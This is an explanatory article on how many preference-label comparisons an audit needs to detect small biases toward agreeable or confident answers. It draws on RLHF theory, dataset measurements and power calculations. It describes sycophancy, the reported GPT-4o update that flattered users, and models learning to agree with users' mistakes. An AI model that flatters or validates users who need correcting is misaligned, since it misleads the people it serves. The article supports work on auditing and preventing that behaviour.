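# Statistical power of pre-training audits for small sycophancy biases in preference labels

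## What does an audit of preference labels test, and what is a false negative?

Developers train chat models partly on preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model. If judges favour answers that agree with the user, a model trained on their choices can learn the same bias. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. In a label audit, a developer checks the labels for a bias toward agreeing with the user before training on them.

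In an invented example, a user preparing a school talk writes that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the Sun, and asks for an opening sentence. One answer praises the idea and supplies a sentence about the Earth moving closer to the Sun. The other explains that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, adds that the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, and offers an opening about the tilt. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice between them make up a preference pair.

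An annotator who picks the answer about the Sun's warmth rewards agreement with a mistake, but one such choice proves little, since she may have liked the prose. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels show which answer a judge preferred but not why. An auditor therefore has to look for a pattern across many pairs.

### From labels to a chat model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method in three steps. The developer first teaches a raw language model to follow instructions, then collects preference labels and uses them to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single numerical score for an answer to a prompt. Finally, the developer adjusts the instruction-following model until its answers score higher.

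The Bradley–Terry model usually supplies the link between labels and scores. It assumes that the rewards r(A) and r(B) of two answers fix the chance that a judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one unit gives it a 73% chance. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, which equals the log-odds of A winning. To train the reward model, the developer minimises the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs, which moves the scores toward values that reproduce the judges' choices. Suppose judges pick the agreeing answer in 52% of comparisons between otherwise equally good answers. The best-fitting reward for agreement is then log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. This bonus is small, but optimisation in the last step can enlarge its effect.

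Collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove a bias that the judges share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish errors that scatter independently around the judges' true preference, which average out as the dataset grows, from shifts that push many judgements in the same direction, which do not. Their paper is about raters working under stress and offers a hypothesis rather than measurements, but the statistical argument applies to any shared bias, including one toward agreement.

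In the last step the developer maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. A small β lets the model go a long way in pursuit of reward. (Some authors use β for the inverse, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can reach the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution to the maximisation problem above. In that solution the reward of an answer equals β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model gives it. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only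 the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the chat model itself:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as before. DPO therefore uses the same pairs and Bradley–Terry assumption as the longer method, and a bias in the labels carries over to the chat model with either method.

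A pre-training audit of preference labels takes place before a model is trained on those preferences. In most writing on language models, "pre-training" instead means the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. The audit comes much later than that stage, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well.

Even if an audit correctly finds that preference labels are unbiased, the model may still be sycophantic because of earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three openly documented model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage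 points on average.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

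### Which pairs count, and for what

Agreement is often the right response. If the user in the example had written that the tilt of the axis causes the seasons, the better answer would have agreed, and an annotator would have been right to choose it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, want or think of themselves when the answer should have corrected them, added a caveat or pushed back. Their automated grader first labels the user's claim, from valid through contested to invalid, with allowance for matters of faith or private experience. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An auditor who skips the first step measures a preference for agreement in general, which is partly harmless.

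Confident tone is also a separate feature, because the answer that corrects the user about the seasons and the one that agrees could each be blunt or tentative. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early audit of human preference data, had a language model compare answers on assertiveness and, separately, on whether they matched the user's beliefs. A developer may audit for either feature.

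Even "confident" needs a more precise definition before anyone counts pairs. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that annotators marked down hedged answers but did not favour emphatic expressions of certainty over plain statements. An audit that compares emphatic answers with plain ones could therefore find no bias in data where comparing plain answers with hedged ones would reveal one. Reward models also penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty.

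Many pairs give no direct evidence about the feature an auditor has chosen to test. If both answers go along with the user's mistake about the Sun, for example, the choice between them doesn't directly show a bias toward agreement. The auditor needs mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make the corresponding point about training, that only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can shift the reward of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones.

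The bias, written δ, is the share of mixed pairs in which the answer with the feature won, minus 50%. If the agreeing answer wins 52% of mixed pairs, δ is 2 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Both would raise δ, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

δ is zero at fifty per cent, where the labels as a whole neither favour nor penalise the feature. A δ of zero does not show that the annotators judged well. Where users are plainly wrong, careful annotators should pick the correction most of the time, which would put δ far below zero.

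### The audit as a hypothesis test

Auditors usually see a sample of pairs, and samples vary by chance. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times will seldom land heads exactly 500 times, and a set of labels with no bias will seldom split exactly in half. The standard tool for distinguishing a real bias from chance variation is a hypothesis test.

The null hypothesis is that the true share among mixed pairs is 50%. The alternative is that the share is 50% plus δ, where δ is not zero. The auditor then chooses a significance level, conventionally 5%, which is the risk of reporting a bias when none exists. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this cut-off is part of a study's design, so the auditor fixes it before seeing the data and does not change it afterwards.

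Such a test can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the auditor reports a bias in labels that have none, and in a false negative, the auditor misses a bias that exists. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the labels are biased. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) defines it roughly as the chance that a test will detect a true effect. The significance level caps the rate of false positives whatever the sample size, but the rate of false negatives depends on how many pairs the auditor has and how large the bias is. A power figure is therefore meaningful only when it is given with the size of bias it refers to.

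Suppose an auditor has 1,000 mixed pairs and the true bias is 2 points, so the true share of wins for the agreeing answer is 52%. The standard error, the typical distance between the share in a sample and the true share, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which is 3.1 points. The auditor will therefore report a lean toward agreement only if the agreeing answer wins at least about 531 pairs. The expected count is 520, about 0.7 standard errors below that threshold, so a sample reaches 531 about 24% of the time.

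| True state of the labels | Audit reports a bias | Audit reports no significant bias |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (50%) | 5% (false positive) | 95% |
| Bias of 2 points (52%) | 24% (power) | 76% (false negative) |

Three in four of these audits miss the bias, even though it is real in every sample. An auditor who cares only about a lean toward agreement can run a one-sided test, which lowers the detection threshold to 2.6 points and raises the power to about 35%, but still misses the bias nearly two times in three. Auditing more pairs also raises the power, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so detecting a bias half as large with the same power takes about four times as many pairs.

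A finding of no significant bias does not show that the labels are unbiased. Suppose the sample matches the truth exactly, with 520 wins for the agreeing answer. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if there were no bias, is about 0.21. This is above the 0.05 cut-off, so the auditor reports no significant bias. But the 95% confidence interval for δ runs from about −1 to +5 points. The data are therefore consistent with no bias, with the true bias of 2 points, and with a bias more than twice as large.

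Greenland and colleagues list treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect among the common misinterpretations of statistical tests. Such a result means only that the null hypothesis is one of many hypotheses that the data do not contradict. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly describe nonsignificant results as showing no effect.

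The lower an audit's power, the less a clean result shows about whether the labels are biased. *Replication of null results* notes that even a study designed for 80% power has a 20% chance of missing the effect it was looking for. An audit with 24% power to detect a 2-point bias gives a clean result 76% of the time when that bias is present and 95% of the time when the labels have no bias. A clean result therefore favours unbiased labels by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. A developer who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the audit should be about 56% confident after a clean result that the labels are unbiased.

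## How large are the biases toward agreeable and confident answers in real preference data?

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the size of the bias it has to find, and several teams have measured that bias in real datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who graded three public collections of human choices, give the most detailed figures. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, an open platform, users ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer. For Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

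The team drew up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user makes at least one claim. This left 18,060 pairs from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 four-way choices from Community Alignment. The team split each four-way choice into three pairs, each comparing the chosen answer with one of the others. Its automated grader assessed the claims and the answers, and the answer rated higher on a seven-step scale counted as more agreeable.

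To check the grader, three of the authors marked 299 answers for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched their majority on 275 answers (92%), and it matched expert labels on 92 of 99 items in a second set. In all 24 disagreements in the first set, the grader marked inappropriate agreement where most of the authors did not. The three had discussed conflicting cases before settling on their labels, which makes them look more consistent than independent judges would. Deciding which of two answers is more agreeable is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. When three grader models compared the same 14,201 pairs, any two of them gave the same result on only 54% to 61% of the pairs, partly because they disagreed about what counts as a tie.

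### From a win–loss gap to a bias

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a win–loss gap, which is the share of all pairs in which the chosen answer is more agreeable than the rejected one minus the share in which it is less agreeable. The total includes ties, which δ excludes.

In HH-RLHF the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equal in the rest. The gap is 35.5 − 24.9 = 10.6 points. Mixed pairs make up 35.5 + 24.9 = 60.4% of the data, and the more agreeable answer won 35.5 / 60.4 = 58.8% of them, so δ is 8.8 points. The general rule is

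δ = gap / (2 × share of pairs that are mixed)

The 2 is needed because moving one mixed pair from the losses to the wins changes the gap twice as much as it changes the share of wins.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Tie | Chosen answer less agreeable | Win–loss gap | Mixed pairs won by the more agreeable answer | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% | +8.8 |
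| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% | +8.9 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% | +2.5 |

HH-RLHF has a wider gap than Chatbot Arena, but their δ values are practically the same because Arena has more ties. Confusing the two measures leads to the wrong sample size, since the number of pairs needed scales with the inverse square of the bias. An auditor who mistook Community Alignment's gap of 1.5 for its δ would ask for almost three times as many mixed pairs as necessary, while one who mistook HH-RLHF's gap of 10.6 for its δ would ask for about a third too few.

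Sampling error is small at these sample sizes. The binomial formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.9 points on δ for HH-RLHF and ±1.2 for Chatbot Arena. For Community Alignment, the margin is between ±1.0 and ±1.7, because each choice supplies three pairs that share a chosen answer, so the pairs are not independent.

The choice of grader affects the estimates more than chance does. Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded large parts of the data. Across the three graders, δ ranges from 6.2 to 8.8 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.9 to 10.6 in Chatbot Arena and from 1.6 to 6.0 in Community Alignment. Every estimate is positive, but in Community Alignment, which has the smallest bias, the highest is nearly four times the lowest. The gap doesn't reflect much of this spread, since it moves only between 1.5 and 3.4 points.

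### Agreement with claims that are wrong

These totals include agreement with users who are right. Broken down by the validity and subject of the user's claim, the gaps vary a good deal:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
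| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row is the most troubling. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, they voted for the more agreeable answer far more often than not. Mixed pairs cannot exceed 100% of the total, so δ must be at least half the gap, or at least 11.7 points here. In Community Alignment, preferences after the same kind of claim leaned slightly toward the less agreeable answer.

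The gap also varies with the user's manner and the stakes, though not in the same way in every dataset. In Chatbot Arena, users who held a valid view and seemed closed to disagreement showed a gap of 21.8 points, compared with 13.4 for those who seemed open to it. When open-minded Arena users were wrong, the gap was −3.5, so they slightly preferred being corrected. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

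Some of these subsets are small. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, which does not fit the dataset's reputation for labels that don't favor flattery. But that figure comes from 375 pairs, of which about 180 are mixed, and the 95% margin of error on δ is at least ±7 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often an answer agreed when it should not have. Chosen answers were flagged for this only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers interpret these small gaps as a sign that the bias weakens where agreement is inappropriate.

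The gap in HH-RLHF is small mainly because only 15.2% of pairs set an answer flagged as inappropriate against an unflagged one. Crowdworkers chose the flagged answer in 8.8 / 15.2 = 58% of those pairs. Converted to δ, that is a bias of about 8 points, nearly the same as for agreement in general. The flagged answer won about 55% of such pairs in Chatbot Arena and 50.4% in Community Alignment.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and challenge a valid claim. When only one of the two answers in a pair did this, that answer won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 41% in HH-RLHF. Part of the overall preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of bad corrections.

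### Holding other features fixed

An agreeing answer may also be friendlier, better written or closer to what the user asked for, and a simple count of wins can't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of these other qualities. Sharma and colleagues tried to separate them in 2023. They took 15,000 random pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, relevance and humour. One feature, agreement with the user's beliefs, preferences and biases, combined a question about views the user had stated with one about views the user had implied.

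They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the annotator's choice from all the features at once:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The weight α measures how strongly a feature affects the choice. If two answers differ in only one feature, the one with more of it wins with probability σ(α), and the difference between that probability and 50% can be compared with δ. The largest effects were about 6 points, or a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs ranked first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

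The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The listed features therefore predict choices about as well as a large model given the full text.

The regression was Bayesian, meaning it combined the data with a prior assumption, here that most effects are close to zero. This prior tends to pull estimates toward zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger than 6 points. Overlapping features are a harder problem, because the regression can attribute one feature's effect to another. If annotators like answers that are both agreeable and engaging, the regression has to divide the effect between the two.

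In the paper's appendix, Sharma and colleagues tested how far the results depend on such choices. They refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also removed features one by one to imitate an unmeasured influence. Matching the user's beliefs stayed among the strongest predictors throughout, though an authoritative tone overtook it in some runs. These checks make an accident of sampling unlikely, but they can't rule out an unmeasured feature that differs from all the measured ones. The regression also does not distinguish agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones.

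A smaller experiment in the same paper used 266 misconceptions. For each, the team wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a helpful one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. δ would be negative for such labels, even though some individual choices favored the false answer. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, whereas Chatbot Arena voters are usually judging replies to their own claims.

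### Emotional validation and accepted premises

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, which a model can show without endorsing any particular claim. They looked in preference data for answers that validate the user's feelings, phrase advice as loose suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accept a premise that should be challenged. GPT-4o marked each of these three forms as present or absent, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 83% to 88% of a test sample.

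They applied these labels to 1,445 requests for personal advice from three datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys) and to 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Feature | Advice queries: chosen | Advice queries: rejected | HH-RLHF: chosen | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirect wording | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the premise | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

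The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant in both collections. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, the team compared the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, so these pairs contrast more sharply than ordinary ones.

When a feature is either present or absent, the chosen rate minus the rejected rate equals the win–loss gap, because pairs in which both answers have the feature cancel out. The gap for validating feelings in the advice queries is therefore 5 points. Calculating δ exactly requires the share of mixed pairs, but that share can't exceed the sum of the two rates, here 71%, so δ is at least 5 / (2 × 0.71), or about 3.5 points. In HH-RLHF the gap is only 1 point, but at most 9% of pairs can be mixed, so the minimum δ is between 5 and 6 points. That minimum is very rough because the two rates are rounded, but it illustrates how a strong preference about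 a rare feature can produce almost no difference between the overall rates.

The row on premises combines two opposite biases. HH-RLHF has a "helpful" part and a "harmless" part, and many prompts in the harmless part are requests that a model ought to refuse. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each. In the helpful part, 79% of chosen answers accepted the user's premise, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the harmless part, rejected answers accepted it more often (49%, compared with 31% of chosen ones), probably because the chosen answers include many refusals. Each difference implies a δ of around 9 points or more, but in opposite directions, so they cancelled out in the evenly mixed sample. An audit of such a mixture would find almost no bias however many pairs it used. The biases would no longer cancel if one part supplied more pairs than the other.

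### Confident and hedged answers

The evidence on confidence is thinner and mostly older. *Relying on the Unreliable* reported an aversion to hedging based on phrase counts. The researchers compiled 105 phrases that express doubt and 76 that express certainty, then searched for them in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model. The datasets were HH-RLHF, two OpenAI sets comparing web-research answers and summaries, and one synthetic set.

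Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72% versus 2.95%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, which suggests that they disliked explicit certainty as well as doubt.

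These numbers give only rough estimates of δ. At most 9.5% of pairs can contain one hedged and one unhedged text, so a gap of 0.55 points implies a bias against hedging of at least 2.9 points. If "9% less often" means that hedged texts' share of wins in such pairs was nine points lower than that of unhedged texts, the bias against hedging was 4.5 points. A search for set phrases also misses doubt expressed in other ways, and it does not check whether the doubt was justified.

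In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and collected 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another rated how assertive and persuasive each answer was. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, and authoritative ones scored only slightly above the standard version.

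A correlation between ratings is different from a bias in pairwise choices and does not convert to δ. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that better answers may sound more assured. The instruction to be cautious also raised models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and people have good reason to rate refusals lower.

The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves and found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative ones, while crowdworkers had reported errors in only 2.2%. Among the cautious answers, the researchers found errors in 12.5% and crowdworkers in 7.1%. These figures exclude refusals. Confident writing seems to have made errors harder to notice, so annotators trying to reward accuracy would unintentionally reward confidence.

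Sharma and colleagues found a clearer preference for confidence, with an authoritative tone ranking second only to matching the user's beliefs. Their question to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly lacking nuance. By this definition, a plain answer can be more authoritative than a hedged one even without a phrase such as "I'm certain". All three results would follow if annotators penalise hedging and care little about added emphasis.

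The 2026 figures on indirect wording only partly fit that account. In the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 45% of chosen answers and 51% of rejected ones used indirect wording, so annotators leaned toward directness. In the harmless part, they leaned toward indirect wording, which appeared in 49% of chosen answers and 31% of rejected ones. But phrases such as "you might want to try" soften advice without expressing doubt about a fact, so Cheng and colleagues measured something related to confidence rather than confidence itself.

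### Why the estimates differ

The table shows the main results on a common scale where the data allow. Positive values mean a preference for the feature. The margins cover only sampling error, assuming independent pairs unless noted.

| Dataset | Feature and source | Reported measure | δ, in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | More agreeable (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Gap +10.6 | +8.8 | ±0.9; 6.2 to 8.8 across graders |
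| Chatbot Arena | More agreeable (same source) | Gap +8.6 | +8.9 | ±1.2; 8.9 to 10.6 across graders |
| Community Alignment | More agreeable (same source) | Gap +1.5 | +2.5 | Up to ±1.7, allowing for shared answers; 1.6 to 6.0 across graders |
| HH-RLHF | Inappropriate agreement (same source) | Gap +2.3 | About +8 | ±1.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Inappropriate agreement (same source) | Gap +2.0 | About +5 | ±1.9 |
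| Community Alignment | Inappropriate agreement (same source) | Gap +0.1 | About +0.4 | Up to ±2.6, allowing for shared answers |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Matches user's beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | Regression effect, other features equal | Up to about +6 | Strong in every refit, but its rank varies |
| Advice queries | Validates feelings (Cheng and colleagues) | 38% of chosen, 33% of rejected | At least about +3.5 | Significant at the 5% level |
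| Four datasets | Hedging (*Relying on the Unreliable*) | 4.47% of chosen, 5.02% of rejected | −2.9 or stronger | Significant; set phrases only |
| Summaries, product texts, how-to answers | Assertiveness (Hosking and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.68 with quality | Not convertible | Cause unclear |

Much of the difference between datasets may come from who labels them. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment asks annotators from several countries to compare answers that reflect different values. Language does not seem to explain the difference, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points, even smaller than in the full dataset. But the datasets also differ in subject matter. Users make claims about themselves in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and in about 10% of those from Chatbot Arena. No one has yet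 had the same people label all three sets of prompts, which would be needed to separate the annotators' influence from that of the questions.

The estimated bias depends on how agreement is defined, even within one dataset. In HH-RLHF, it ranges from about 9 points when agreement means a higher place on the agreeableness scale to zero when it means accepting the user's premise (measured on an even mixture of the dataset's two parts). The definition also affects how many pairs contain answers that differ in agreement. The share is 60% with a seven-step scale, where a small difference in tone is enough to separate two answers, but only 15% with the flag for inappropriate agreement.

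The regression's 6 points is probably lower than the 8.8 from simple counting partly because the regression holds other features fixed, though the two studies also used different samples and questions. The simple count describes how often agreeable answers win in the data as they stand, while the regression estimates how much of that success would remain if the answers were alike in every other listed feature.

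A developer who collects votes from users on their own conversations, as Chatbot Arena does, can reasonably plan an audit around a bias of 5 to 10 points. A developer whose annotators and prompts are like those of Community Alignment may need an audit that can detect a bias of 2 points or less.

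## How many comparisons are needed to detect a bias of a few points?

An audit needs about 4,900 mixed pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias, and fewer than 800 for a 5-point bias. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent and that the auditor has correctly marked which answer has the feature. Real audits don't fully meet either assumption, so these figures are best treated as minimums.

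### From the standard error to the sample size

In a sample of n mixed pairs, the share won by the agreeing answer has a standard error of 0.5/√n if the labels have no bias. If the true share is 52%, the standard error is 0.4996/√n, so 0.5/√n can be used in both cases.

For the sample to pass the two-sided threshold of 1.96 standard errors in 80% of audits, the true share must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. The bias must therefore satisfy

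δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ²

with δ written as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02. (The 1.96 in the result is 2.80²/4. That it matches the 1.96 of the significance test is a coincidence.) For 90% power, 1.28 takes the place of 0.84 and the rule becomes 2.63/δ². In general the numerator is the square of the z-value for significance plus the z-value for power.

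*Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the American standards institute NIST, gives a slightly fuller formula that uses separate standard errors for the unbiased and biased cases. For a bias of 5 points, it yields 783 pairs instead of 785. The handbook also cites a textbook recommendation to add 1/δ pairs to correct for using a smooth normal curve to approximate whole-number counts of wins. This adds 20 pairs at 5 points and 200 at half a point, at most a few per cent of the total.

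| Bias (δ) | Two-sided, 80% power | Two-sided, 90% power | One-sided, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,050 | 620 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 2,920 | 1,720 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 6,570 | 3,860 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 78,500 | 105,000 | 61,800 |

Because the formula divides by δ², halving the bias quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires only a third more comparisons, whatever the size of the bias.

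Often the number of pairs is already fixed, by the budget or by the dataset. The auditor can then turn the formula round to get the minimum detectable bias:

δ ≈ 1.4/√n

This is larger than the smallest estimate that can reach significance, 0.98/√n. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls that smaller number the critical effect size and recommends reporting it, particularly alongside nonsignificant results.

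| Mixed pairs | Smallest significant estimate | Minimum detectable bias (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

A true bias that only equals the middle column goes undetected half the time, since half of all samples fall below it.

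### When a one-sided test is justified

A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer pairs than a two-sided test, or 1.55/δ² for 80% power. This is because the whole 5% risk of a false positive is on one side, whereas a two-sided test has 2.5% on each side. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level would need as many pairs as the two-sided test.

*How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* argues that one-sided tests are justified in medicine because harmful and ineffective treatments lead to the same decision, not to use them. The same reasoning applies to a label audit if the developer would act on labels that favour agreement but leave alone any that favour correction. It does not apply if the developer would also want to repair labels that punish agreement with users who are right.

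The case for a one-sided test is weaker for confident tone. Annotators in *Relying on the Unreliable* disliked explicit certainty as well as doubt, so an auditor can't be sure which way the labels will lean. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* notes that researchers commonly use two-sided tests in exploratory work so as not to miss an effect in the unexpected direction. The choice of test should come before the data, as *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* advises. Checking which way the labels lean and then running a one-sided test in that direction raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%.

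### The numbers for real datasets

The formula gives the number of mixed pairs needed, but the auditor has to grade ordinary pairs to find them. Dividing that number by the share of pairs that are mixed gives the total number to grade. The table shows these totals for the biases that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, at 80% power with a two-sided test.

| Dataset and feature | δ, in points | Mixed pairs needed | Share of pairs that are mixed | Pairs to grade |
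|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, more agreeable | 8.8 | 250 | 60% | 420 |
| Chatbot Arena, more agreeable | 8.9 | 250 | 48% | 510 |
| HH-RLHF, inappropriate agreement | 7.9 | 310 | 15% | 2,100 |
| Chatbot Arena, inappropriate agreement | 5.3 | 690 | 20% | 3,500 |
| Community Alignment, more agreeable | 2.5 | 3,200 | 30% | 10,500 |

An auditor could detect the bias toward agreeable answers in HH-RLHF with one or two afternoons of reading. Detecting a bias toward the stricter feature, agreement where the user needed correcting, takes five times as many pairs, almost entirely because mixed pairs are rarer.

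The bias in Community Alignment is hard to detect and requires about 3,200 mixed pairs. The audit had about 9,900, which would give it a minimum detectable bias of 1.4 points if all the pairs were independent. Under the pessimistic assumption that the three pairs from each four-way choice carried no more information than one, the audit had the equivalent of 3,300 mixed pairs, barely more than required. Its minimum detectable bias would then be 2.4 points, and it would have had about 82% power to detect the bias it found.

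The choice of grader matters more than this. The three graders' estimates range from 1.6 points, which would take about 7,700 mixed pairs to detect, to 6.0 points, which would take about 550. An audit planned around one grader's estimate can therefore use several times too many or too few pairs.

### Evidence from comparisons between models

The same inverse-square rule applies when developers ask people which of two chat models is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) derives it from the KL divergence between the distribution of a judgement's outcomes under a bias of δ and the distribution under no bias. For biases up to 25 points, this divergence lies between 2δ² and 2.25δ².

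When the true bias is 2 points, each judgement raises the log-likelihood of that bias relative to no bias by 0.0008 on average. The contributions of independent judgements add up, so 4,900 pairs raise it by about 3.9. A typical sample of that size is therefore about 50 times as probable under the 2-point bias as under no bias.

Lee proves that the sum of any test's false-positive rate and worst-case false-negative rate is at least ½e^(−K), where K is the total KL divergence. Error rates of 5% and 20% therefore require K to be at least 0.69, which takes about 870 pairs at a bias of 2 points. The ordinary test needs more than five times as many, so the theorem doesn't give the exact number required, and Lee doesn't claim that it does. It does show that no test using the same wins and losses can avoid the inverse-square rule. For planning, Lee recommends the familiar 2.63/δ², at 90% power.

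Lee then looked at Chatbot Arena votes for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements each. In 6 of the 34 pairs (17.6%), the better model's share of wins was within 10 points of 50%. The median margin in this group was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgements to detect with 90% power. With only 34 pairs, the true proportion could plausibly be from under 10% to about a third. In a dataset of code-writing contests, where voters could run the programs, 27 of 66 model pairs fell within 10 points. However, Lee required only at least 10 decisive votes per pair in that dataset, and margins based on so few votes are very noisy.

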